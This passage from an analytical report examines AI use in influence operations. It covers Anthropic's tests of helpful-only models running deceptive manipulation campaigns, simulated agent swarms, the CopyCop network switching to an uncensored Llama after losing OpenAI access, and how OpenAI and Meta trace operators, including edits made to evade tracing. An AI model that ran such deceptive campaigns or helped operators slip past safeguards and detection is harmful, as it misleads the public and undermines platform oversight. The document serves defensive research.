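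By September, Anthropic was using a harder version of the test. The model had to run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks, acquire accounts, track its results and recover from bans and posting limits. The company ran each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty and reported the median score out of 32.

| Helpful-only model | Test | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
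| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026, share of 70 criteria | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026, share of 70 criteria | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, share of 70 criteria | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September 2026, points out of 32 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026, points out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026, points out of 32 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
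| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026, points out of 32 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The April and September scores use different scales, so the table can't show how much models improved between the two tests. In the September test, Mythos 5.1 scored clearly higher than the other models and close to the maximum. Anthropic later placed Opus 5.5 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic compares these results with two thresholds. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that normally needs several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the Tier 2 range, but the company called the result inconclusive. The test had become too easy to separate models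 near the threshold, and Claude played the people Mythos 5.1 was trying to influence.

That caution is reasonable about persuasion but less reassuring about labour, because setting up accounts, scheduling posts and replacing banned personas don't require a human target. A model that does these tasks well in a simulator could still fail against a real platform's defences, but even if it persuaded no one, it could save an operator many hours.

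The fully trained versions generally refused both scenarios from the start, and Mythos Preview's completion rate fell to nearly zero. This is a good result against operators who openly ask for a voter suppression campaign, but the test didn't cover someone who asks for scheduling software in one conversation and slogans in another. Operators also can't download the helpful-only Claude, though they can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. If open-weight models trail by about four months on this kind of work, as they did on general capability in May, one could match Mythos 5.1's scores by early 2027.

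### Swarms, simulated and real

Some researchers expect operators to combine many such agents into "malicious AI swarms". Each agent would keep a stable identity and remember past conversations. The agents would pursue a shared goal across several platforms, vary their wording, test which messages worked and adapt with little human direction. A swarm could join an online community, take part in ordinary discussions for months and gradually make a fringe view look popular. The researchers worry most about this false impression of agreement, because people often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it.

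A swarm wouldn't need to post identical text, so platforms would have to look for subtler signs of coordination. But the forecast combines abilities that researchers have mostly seen separately, and an operator would still need accounts that survive long enough to earn trust.

Luca Luceri's team at the University of Southern California tested how AI agents coordinate. They filled a simulated social network with dozens of agents, some playing operators and others playing ordinary users. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, the operator agents developed a strategy after a single instruction to support a candidate. The team compared agents that knew only their goal, agents that also knew who their teammates were, and agents that discussed and voted on a plan. Agents that knew their teammates coordinated almost as closely as those that planned together, repeating one another's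 messages and spreading the same hashtags.

As coordination increased, the agents formed tighter clusters, told more similar stories and reposted more in sync. Platforms already look for these patterns, so swarms may be easier to detect than feared. An operator could try to instruct agents to avoid these patterns, but that might sacrifice some of the benefit of coordinating.

No simulation of this kind can show how many people a swarm would win over. The ordinary users are also language models, which may respond to a friendly stranger's political post that a person would scroll past. A simulated platform enforces only the rules its designers thought of, while a real one changes its defences after an attack. The simulation also leaves out constraints on real operators, who have to pay for phone numbers and can lose a year's work when a journalist exposes them.

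*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel deployed hundreds of AI agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts and used them to publish false posts about politics. US officials said these were among the first campaigns in which agents handled every stage.

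The operators built the agents on Chinese open-weight models and had turned off the safeguards in most cases, so refusals by Claude or ChatGPT did not affect the agents' work. The campaigns were crude, which fits the view that running a campaign well is harder than automating it. They may also have been crude because the operators went without the best hosted models, in which case access controls did hinder them. No one has compared the same operators using both kinds of model, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

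### Manipulation in safety frameworks

Developers disagree about whether to test for manipulation before release or police it as misuse afterwards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, tracked persuasion from 2023 alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" risk for persuasion. The model's political articles were no more persuasive overall than those of professional writers, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons.

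In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. This makes some sense for ChatGPT, since a test before release can't reveal who will post the text or under what name. It makes less sense for models that people can download, such as gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight models OpenAI released four months later, whose private users it cannot investigate. OpenAI had retrained the larger one to see how dangerous it could become in biology and hacking, but not in persuasion.

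Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also treats manipulation as a risk to assess before release. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised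 targeting.

OpenAI signed the code a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, and so took on a duty to assess manipulation. Anthropic also signed, and uses its two manipulation tiers to meet the code's requirements. Meta, the developer of the Llama models, declined to sign.

The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Llama 3.1 8B, which Hackenburg and colleagues made about as persuasive as GPT-4o, was trained with less than a tenth of that number.

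## A Russian-linked news network that moved to models it runs itself

DCWeekly was a website that posed as a Washington news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. In September 2023, its operators began rewriting its articles with an OpenAI model. By late 2024, the network that had grown around the site had its own server for AI tools. The network's articles are public and its operators were careless, so outsiders can estimate what the operation gained from a hosted model and what it lost when it stopped using one.

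### DCWeekly before and after it used AI

The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly in December 2023. Its operators had built the site from a commercial template and made up its journalists. They used it to make invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, appear to come from an American source. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. An operation reaches Category Five on the Breakout Scale if a politician repeats its claims.

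A news site with only a dozen or so stories would look odd, so the operators surrounded their invented stories with thousands of ordinary articles taken from other outlets. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied this filler in *Generative propaganda*. They downloaded nearly every post after researchers had identified the operation but before the BBC made it public, and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

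Until September 20, the operators copied every article word for word from a handful of other websites, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a strongly partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They sometimes replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's. On September 20 the wording became original, and searches for phrases from the articles found no matches. Many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories that other outlets had published that day. One also carried the notice "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Models can misstate their own version, so the notice is better evidence that the operators used an OpenAI model than that they used GPT-3 specifically.

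The abrupt change created a natural experiment. The researchers didn't choose when the site would adopt AI, but they could compare the same outlet before and after a known date. In a true experiment, they would have given AI to some outlets at random and not others. Here they had one outlet and no comparison group, so anything else that changed in September 2023 could look like an effect of AI.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because the site had slowed down a lot in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the gain. They also used regression discontinuity, which fits separate trends to the weeks before and after the switch and tests for a jump between them. They found a significant jump, but the slow weeks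 just before the switch probably inflate it, so the 2.4 figure is more reliable.

It isn't obvious why a model would raise output. Musser's cost model compared machine drafting with writing by hand, but DCWeekly had been copying articles, which takes even less work than rewriting them. A possible explanation comes from leaked text in some articles, which included the model's score for the original story's importance and its reasons for the score. A Fox News story about alleged abuses by the US tax authority got 75. The operators may have used these scores to pick stories automatically. If they automated publishing at the same time, ordinary software was responsible for some of the extra articles.

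The model most clearly helped the operators disguise where their articles came from and change their slant. A reader who searched for a suspicious sentence would no longer find the original article. Before September, the operators had needed to find articles that already had the right slant. Now they could also use Russian state media, which the model translated, and mainstream English-language news, which it rewrote in the tone they wanted. It sometimes left a note at the end explaining that the article criticised US support for the war in Ukraine or favoured Republicans.

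Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to divide the text into 28 topics, then calculated each article's entropy, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and high when it mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, although they call it almost double. But this average measures how much a typical article mixed topics, and a site can cover more subjects without mixing them within each article.

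In a separate test, the researchers found much more content about guns and crime in October than in June. Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, and war coverage could have caused some of the increase, but a sizeable part remained after the researchers controlled for discussion of Israel and Ukraine. The operators had also switched from the Gateway Pundit to Fox News as a source, which could explain the new subjects just as well as AI could.

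To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. Participants read an article, then rated their agreement with its main claim and the credibility of the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site about equally credible whichever period the article came from.

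The older articles were copied from established outlets, so matching them was a good result for the model. But with only ten articles sampled from each period, a modest loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

### From one site to hundreds

The security company Recorded Future calls the wider network CopyCop and treats Storm-1516 as another name for it. The Clemson researchers followed rumours about Zelenskyy from the Storm-1516 campaign into Google searches. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs the websites. In March 2024 Dougan said he owned the new sites and denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

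Dougan's own messages make the denial hard to believe. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), which draws on a hacked archive of them, reports that in May 2022 an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, asked Dougan to promote two Telegram channels that were spreading a conspiracy theory about American laboratories. Dougan did so immediately. The officer's cover job was at the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the ultranationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* (gnidaproject) cites leaked documents that suggest the campaign also coordinates with the Presidential Administration.

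Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) described twelve sites, including the Boston Times and the London Crier. The operators registered the Miami Chronicle's web address in February 2024, but the site claimed to have been "Giving the Florida News since 1937". By March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000 articles, not counting DCWeekly's, and the sites seemed to upload new ones automatically every hour.

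The network seems to have published articles without anyone reading them first. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site contained the operators' instruction to rewrite a story "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Recorded Future judged from other leftover phrases that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models.

Recorded Future published these findings on May 9, 2024. Its later report, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), found that the operators registered nearly all of 120 new web addresses between May 10 and May 12. Investigators had linked the original sites through a shared visitor counter, so the operators left it off the new ones and lost their detailed traffic figures. They moved most of the hosting from Russia to the United States and left fewer traces of AI in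 the text. They also gave the new sites 1,041 invented journalists, usually ten per site.

The network kept growing. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had found 167 sites by the time of a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new ones in the first nine months of 2025. At least 141 posed as French media, 94 targeted the German election and 35 targeted Americans. A fake fact-checking organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, three languages the network had not used before. These counts depend partly on how hard investigators looked, and they don't show how many articles each site published.

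In June 2024, Recorded Future found little or no sharing of the network's AI-written articles on social media, except for those on one French site. Of the 35 American sites it found in 2025, only six had published a story the network had made up or been mentioned on social media.

The network did much better with stories that people wrote for a particular purpose, often with a fake video. One post claiming that Zelenskyy had bought a former home of King Charles got more than 250,000 views in 24 hours. Others got far fewer views. A video about a student who had supposedly died in French police custody got about 13,000, and one accusing the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, of helping a Russian steel company evade sanctions got 2,700.

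The AI-written articles probably help by making a site look established to someone who follows a link to one of these stories. That doesn't require especially good writing, and fewer articles might work nearly as well.

### How researchers identified the model

No outside researcher has published an inspection of the network's server. Recorded Future inferred what was on it from material the operators published or showed in public.

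| Clue | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train models on | A Llama model that someone has altered to stop it refusing requests |
| A February 2025 article on one of the sites contained a model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023 | A model trained on data from about that time |
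| In March 2025, a web domain with ties to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with private models | A model on the network's own server |
| Dougan's June 2025 interview on French television showed a script that restarted Ollama, a program for running models privately | A model on the network's own server |

Dougan's word alone would be weak evidence, since he has also claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the fake hacker persona that Russian intelligence used to leak the Democratic Party's emails. But the login page and the script don't depend on his honesty, unless he staged them. The U.S. Treasury supported the same conclusion at the end of December 2024, when it announced in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise had built a server for its AI tools with money from the GRU.

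The evidence for a particular model is weaker. Recorded Future named two candidates, Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi, because they were the most popular uncensored versions of a Llama model with roughly the right knowledge cut-off. An operator could easily have picked a less popular one. The company's report also gives the base model as Llama 3.1 8B, but both candidates are versions of the earlier Llama 3 8B. The cut-off it cites, March 2023, is also that of the earlier model, and is two months later than the date in the article. The cut-offs that models output are often wrong, so the two-month gap doesn't rule out either candidate.

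The network could also be using several models to write the articles on its hundreds of sites, since operators with a private server can still open ChatGPT accounts. The clues are good evidence that the operators acquired a private alternative, but not proof that they stopped using hosted models completely.

### Why the network moved

The best evidence that access controls caused the move comes from Russian documents that a European intelligence service obtained. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*, a post by the blogger Dissent (2024), quotes the Washington Post's account of them. Dougan's sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems in spring 2024, and he needed another way to generate content. The GRU made some of its payments to him after that.

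The events happened in the order one would expect if a control had pushed him out, but "difficulty" could mean several things. OpenAI may have banned the network's accounts. It had good reason to look for those accounts, because journalists and researchers had been writing about the network's use of AI since December 2023. However, CopyCop isn't among the five operations described in OpenAI's May 2024 report. A payment could also have failed, or a VPN could have stopped working. OpenAI's regional block on Russia can't be the whole explanation, because the network had been using the company's models for months.

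The Treasury gave a slightly different reason for the server, saying that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise wanted to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block its work. This could mean the operators worried more about losing their websites than their models. But the network was moving its new sites to American hosts in June 2024 and was still using one in 2025. Since it could find hosting abroad, trouble with AI services is a more likely reason for building a server at home.

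Refusals probably mattered less than bans. OpenAI's models had produced thousands of articles for the network, many with an openly requested political slant. At the Moscow round table, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and that Western models were biased. His complaint was more about the models' outlook than about refused requests, and he made it several months after the access problems began, to an audience he wanted help from. His interest in an uncensored Llama does suggest that refusals bothered him, but they may have been Llama's refusals rather than those of OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused election disinformation requests much more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

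The operators had some reason to fear exposure, since a hosted model's developer can see an operation's prompts and pass on what it learns. They reacted within days when Recorded Future exposed their websites. But Dougan seems to have enjoyed the attention. After the Washington Post reported his work with the GRU, he praised the photograph of himself and sent the article to all his friends, according to Lyndell. He later let a television crew film his software. The GRU may have been more cautious, but nobody has published evidence that it asked him to leave hosted models for secrecy.

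The network almost certainly didn't switch to its own models to save money. Rewriting all 19,000 articles it had published by March 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost about $50, assuming 1,000 words per article and OpenAI's prices early that year ($0.50 per million tokens read and $1.50 per million written). A private server costs far more, and the GRU also helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the network's server.

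The Treasury's December 2024 sanctions came too late to explain the move. Earlier sanctions on Russia may have made Western services harder to buy, and Recorded Future thought this might be why the network avoided Google Analytics. But those sanctions were already in force when DCWeekly started using OpenAI's model, and they didn't stop the network from using American web hosts.

Loss of access is therefore the most likely trigger, though the evidence is a short newspaper account of documents that the public can't read. The Treasury's statement is consistent with that account but may draw on the same intelligence. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, just as the operators needed a replacement, and Dougan had a sponsor willing to pay for the hardware. He might have moved even without the access problems once he wanted a model trained on Russian state media, since he could alter Llama's weights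 himself.

### What the operators gave up

Under the theory of switching, an operator with a good alternative should lose little from a ban. CopyCop's most visible loss was reliability. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. Some articles from 2025 contain a model's confused replies to requests for JSON, a structured format that lets software publish text automatically. In place of one article, the software published a message that the source text was unclear and more context was needed.

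Recorded Future argues that the private model makes such mistakes more likely, which seems plausible. But the network had made similar mistakes with OpenAI's models, including the instruction it left in more than 90 articles. Nobody has counted errors per thousand articles before and after the move, so the loss of reliability could be small. Better software would catch many of these errors whichever model produced them.

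The candidate models have 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good gaming computer. A model of that size can handle most of the network's work, which is rewriting existing news. It would be less reliable for research or programming. It may also write poor Swahili, since Meta intended Llama 3 mainly for English.

The move also took money and time, and it probably made the operators easier to expose. An operator can disguise the small payment for an OpenAI account, but a server in an apartment required repeated payments from an intelligence agency, and records of GRU funding ended up with a European intelligence service. The Washington Post's report and the sanctions followed within months. Other evidence already connected Dougan to Russia, so he might have faced both anyway, but the payments gave investigators more evidence. Dougan himself seems to have gained little, since Lyndell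 found that he worked for the Russian state for almost no money.

There is no sign that the network's output fell for long. The number of known sites rose from twelve in early 2024 to several hundred in 2025, and the operators added languages and countries. But the number of sites is weak evidence of output, because a dormant site costs little and counts as much as a busy one, so a short interruption could have gone unnoticed. To measure any loss, researchers would need daily article counts through spring 2024, like those Wack and colleagues had for DCWeekly, and a sample of the text to check its quality.

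The network might have lost few readers even if it had published far fewer AI-written articles, because it relied on human-made stories and sympathetic influencers to reach people. In September 2025, Recorded Future still rated CopyCop's impact as significant compared with other Russian networks.

CopyCop is good evidence that an operator can replace a hosted model with an open-weight one and keep going, as some Chinese police operations have also done with local models. The Washington Post first reported the change from documents the European intelligence service had obtained, and Dougan's remarks and mistakes his software published later supported that report. The case is less useful for estimating how often operators make this change, because a more careful one whose documents stayed secret could do so without leaving any public trace. An operator without a state sponsor might find the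 change harder, although a small business could afford to rent or buy a machine that runs an 8-billion-parameter model.

By 2026, Dougan's most pressing access problem came from the Russian government. In March, as the communications regulator Roskomnadzor blocked Telegram and tightened restrictions on VPNs, he complained to friends in Moscow that the censorship would "shut us off completely". A private model would keep working under such restrictions, but he would still need an internet connection to publish its output.

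## The Rybar content farm and how developers trace misuse

Recorded Future had to use a login page and stray text in published articles to infer which model CopyCop was running. Investigators at an AI developer have better evidence when an operator uses a hosted model, because they can read the operator's prompts and the model's outputs. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on three influence operations in enough detail to show how investigators use those records and what they still can't establish.

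| Operation | What operators used ChatGPT for | Signs of origin | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | Batches of comments, posts for the Rybar network, sales pitches | Prompts in Russian, matching posts on Rybar's own channels | Top of Category Three, for wide spread on X and Telegram |
| No Bell | Opinion articles and Facebook posts about African politics | Instructions in Russian from a manager, Facebook Page administrators in Russia and Ukraine | Low Category Four, for articles on African news sites |
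| Trolling Stone | Articles, translations and comments defending Konstantin Rudnev | Prompts in Russian and English, Page administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan | Low Category Four, for articles on regional Argentine news sites |

### One prompt, six audiences

Rybar ("fisherman" in Russian) is a pro-war military blog with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. Mikhail Zvinchuk, a former press officer at Russia's Defence Ministry, founded it with an associate, according to The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*. Some of the text in Fish Food was open propaganda, published under Rybar's own name. But the main user also generated batches of English comments, and OpenAI found many of them, word for word, on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In one case, four Telegram accounts posted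 comments from the same batch, and two of them quoted the other two as though separate people were discussing the news.

OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got from ChatGPT to these accounts, which also seem to have posted material its models hadn't written. Rybar might run the accounts, pay their owners or just supply sympathisers with text. In any of these cases, ChatGPT was used as a content farm, producing text in bulk for others to post.

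The user once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. The account that posted the most popular one had more than 600,000 followers in late January 2026, while the account that posted the least popular one had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference in views better than the use of a model to write the tweets.

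That is probably true, but the comparison can't show whether AI-written text does better or worse than human-written text, because a model wrote all six tweets. Testing that would require comparing them with tweets that people had written for the same accounts. OpenAI also gives follower counts only for the two extremes, and the tweets differed in wording and perhaps in timing.

Follower counts don't explain the whole gap either. If views were proportional to followers, 57 views for 827 followers would imply about 41,000 views for 600,000 followers, less than a third of what the popular tweet received. Reposts or X's recommendations may account for the rest. Some views may also have come from people who saw the tweet more than once, or from other accounts in the network.

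OpenAI's ban took away a convenient way to write tweets, but the account kept its audience. At Musser's average of 44 cents for a handwritten post, a person could have written all seven tweets for about $3. An account with 600,000 followers is much harder to replace, and OpenAI has no power to close it.

The operators' use of a hosted model helped the investigation. Identical wording across many accounts is a useful clue for investigators, and Goldstein and colleagues had expected language models to remove it. The six tweets were worded differently, so a researcher looking only at X would have had little reason to connect them. OpenAI could connect them because it had the original batch.

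### The pitch for Africa

The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. The list included X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify the content. The user also asked for edits to a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. In other prompts, the user asked about electoral procedures in Burundi and Cameroon, and sketched options for a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

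The model would have been a tiny part of that budget. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes invoices from another Russian influence group, which paid a little over €20 a month each for ChatGPT and Claude. Even ten subscriptions at that price would cost well under 1% of $600,000. Nearly all the money would have gone on people, events and paid articles, so losing access to ChatGPT would have made very little difference to a client if the project had gone ahead.

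Rybar may never have carried out the proposals. OpenAI found no matching activity in Africa, and because the proposals were sales pitches, they are better evidence of what Rybar wanted to sell than of what it could deliver.

### The scholar Manuel Godsin

No Bell involved a single ChatGPT account, probably in Russia. The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in edits and detailed feedback in Russian, attributing them to a manager. The name refers to one article, which argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

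Many of the operation's articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no record of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. A photograph used for Godsin also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian legal networking site.

Code for Africa, a data journalism nonprofit, investigated further. The University of Oslo told the nonprofit's researchers that it had no record of Godsin and didn't offer the master's programme listed in his biography. Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026) reports that Code for Africa confirmed 42 of the 53 Godsin articles OpenAI had mentioned. At least 27 websites in eight African countries had published them a total of 77 times. ADF Magazine, a US military publication about Africa, cites the same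 investigation but gives slightly lower figures of 38 articles published 73 times.

More than half of the 77 publications appeared on platforms associated with Independent Media, a large South African publisher. One article claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town. The Sunday Independent retracted the article about a week later, but a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had also covered the story. Vanguard itself had published Godsin's work and removed it after Code for Africa got in touch.

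It isn't clear how many of these articles ChatGPT wrote. Godsin was already publishing in September 2024, almost a year before Meta says the associated Facebook network began operating. OpenAI doesn't claim that its model wrote everything published under his name, so people or other models may have written some of it.

The articles don't seem to have needed good prose to get published, and an operator who can pay for publication has less need of a model that writes well. The user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A Ghanaian site published one article after someone had deleted the dashes, leaving a garbled sentence. Another site, The South African, had labelled a Godsin article as partner content. It removed the article after the investigation and promised tighter control over "paid content".

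The Facebook side of the operation had little success. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company removed 37 accounts and 29 Pages, with about 30,000 followers between them, from a network that had spent around $7,000 on advertisements. One Page, Kenya Watchtower, was previously named Farmtown5, which suggests that the operators bought it.

The operators lost a ChatGPT account, a set of Facebook Pages and a persona that editors had accepted for more than a year. The ChatGPT account was probably the easiest to replace, but the persona may not be hard to replace either. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* (2026) identified 44 suspected fake reporters and experts who had promoted Russian interests, mostly in African media, since 2021, and judged with high confidence that 38 were invented. Russian operators were using fake personas before ChatGPT existed, so a ban could make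 the articles harder to produce without ending the practice.

### Rudnev's defenders in several countries

Trolling Stone was harder to locate. Besides the users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, OpenAI found activity that probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. Most users wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, but the Pakistani user wrote in English and had links to a for-hire operation. The users' shared work on the Rudnev case was better evidence than their locations that they belonged to the same operation.

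One user edited an article that purported to rebut Rolling Stone's reporting. The article appeared online the next day under the name of what seemed to be a Spanish-speaking journalist, and other accounts then linked to it in comments attacking the magazine. The operators used ChatGPT to help create both the article and the comments citing it, which made a single campaign look like several people reaching the same conclusion.

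Russian-speaking users also asked ChatGPT for promotional material for women's groups, some of it about shamanism, yoga and meditation. News reports had linked such activities to recruitment for Rudnev's alleged cult, but OpenAI could not confirm what this material was for. A ban would make it harder for these users to write convincing Argentine Spanish, though they could easily use another company's model instead.

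### How investigators connect an account to an operation

Investigators can search for a model's output online and see who posted it. An exact match is strong evidence when the text is distinctive and the model produced it first. In the Rolling Stone case, the user edited the rebuttal on October 26, 2025, and it was online on October 27. If it had been published first, the match would prove little, because anyone can paste a published article into ChatGPT. Short comments are more likely to match by chance, but finding six from one batch of seven on X is unlikely to be a coincidence.

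Small edits can break an exact match. In both No Bell and Trolling Stone, OpenAI found articles that were still recognisable after someone had removed the em-dashes. A thorough rewrite would be harder to trace, but it would use up some of the time the operator had saved.

The records also contain clues about who the user was. In its February 2025 report, OpenAI judged from the language of prompts and the users' working hours that some accounts probably belonged to people in China. It could also judge from the volume and variety of requests that a person, not an automated program, was entering the prompts. None of this proves who employed the user, because a Russian speaker may live in Uruguay and a contractor may not know the final client.

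Public information can fill some of these gaps. El Horizonte, a Trolling Stone Page, claimed to have an editorial office in Argentina, but Facebook showed only foreign administrators for it. Investigators can also check library catalogues, company registers and photographs. Outsiders can repeat these checks without access to ChatGPT's records, as Code for Africa did with Godsin.

Tips between companies also help developers trace misuse. Meta could see No Bell's accounts, advertising payments and follower numbers, while OpenAI could see the prompts. The lead in that case came from Meta. In another case, OpenAI banned accounts that were helping to run a romance scam and shared its findings with Meta, which traced the activity to what appeared to be a new scam compound in Cambodia.

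Outside researchers sometimes find evidence that a developer would struggle to recognise. All Eyes on Wagner obtained the ChatGPT and Claude invoices of Artur Tevosyan, who coordinated Russian influence work in the Central African Republic. His organisation, Politology, answered to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. One invoice carried the name of a former French embassy employee who had been smeared by media outlets linked to Politology. When the researchers shared the invoices, OpenAI found and suspended a group of related accounts, some of which were already inactive.

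OpenAI told All Eyes on Wagner that the accounts were used mainly to translate and summarise press reviews and to do open-source research. Such routine requests rarely raise suspicion by themselves, but the invoices showed who was making them.

After connecting the evidence, OpenAI describes an operation by its actor, behaviour and content, then assesses its impact. Separating these helps because the content alone often breaks no rule. A real scholar could praise Russia's role in Africa and criticise Britain, but Godsin's articles were part of an influence operation because Godsin didn't exist and the people behind him were hiding. Meta likewise removes covert networks for coordinated deception, whatever their politics.

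### Threat reports since 2024

OpenAI published its first report devoted to influence operations on May 30, 2024, after an earlier one about hackers linked to governments. It covered two operations from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one by STOIC, an Israeli company. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate text and fix code. Some accidentally published ChatGPT's refusals along with their propaganda. OpenAI said its own AI tools had cut the investigations from weeks or months to days. In the full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI conceded that it could not stop every instance of misuse.

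All three operations from February 2026 rated higher on the Breakout Scale than those five, but AI may have contributed little to this. Rybar already had an audience, and the other two operations placed articles on existing news sites. OpenAI may also have become better at finding operations with some reach, or more inclined to write about them.

OpenAI has since started publishing shorter disclosures alongside its collections of cases. Fortune (2026) reports that the company used a blog post to announce its August 2026 bans of users promoting the International Burke Institute. Such posts can warn other companies sooner, but they make trends harder to follow than regular reports would.

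Meta, by contrast, has cut its threat reports from quarterly to twice a year. They cover social media networks in more detail than OpenAI can, including how many accounts Meta removed, how many followers they had and which currencies operators used to buy advertisements. Meta also publishes technical indicators, such as web addresses, that other investigators can search for. Vetted researchers can study formerly public posts from removed networks in a separate archive.

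Every covert influence network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some identifiable way. Some used it for profile photographs, and an Israeli operation used it to automate comments across clusters of fake accounts. Meta says it found the networks through their behaviour, technical clues and connections, which still revealed them when the content looked convincing, though it can't conclude the same about networks it didn't find.

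Google covers the subject in two publications. One of them, the *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026), counts the YouTube channels and advertising accounts Google closed and the websites it blocked from Google News. One entry lists ten channels and 13 web domains that supported Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. In another, Google credits a lead from Meta. The entries are too brief to show what, if anything, operators gained from AI.

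Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examines the misuse of AI directly, but focuses on hacking. It combines evidence from Gemini with security investigations at other organisations and Google's own research. Because Google owns both Gemini and YouTube, it could in principle trace a piece of propaganda from the Gemini prompt to the YouTube audience without a tip from another company.

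Microsoft publishes findings on influence operations through its Threat Analysis Center and its annual Digital Defense Report. It named Storm-1516, and other investigators can use its research even when they study a different model. OpenAI, for example, compared suspicious job applicants who used ChatGPT with earlier findings by Microsoft and Google about a scheme with possible links to North Korea.

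These publications count different things, so their totals can't be compared directly. A ChatGPT account, a Facebook Page and a YouTube channel may all belong to the same operation. In No Bell, the single account OpenAI counted and the 66 accounts and Pages Meta counted were part of the same campaign.

### What outsiders cannot check

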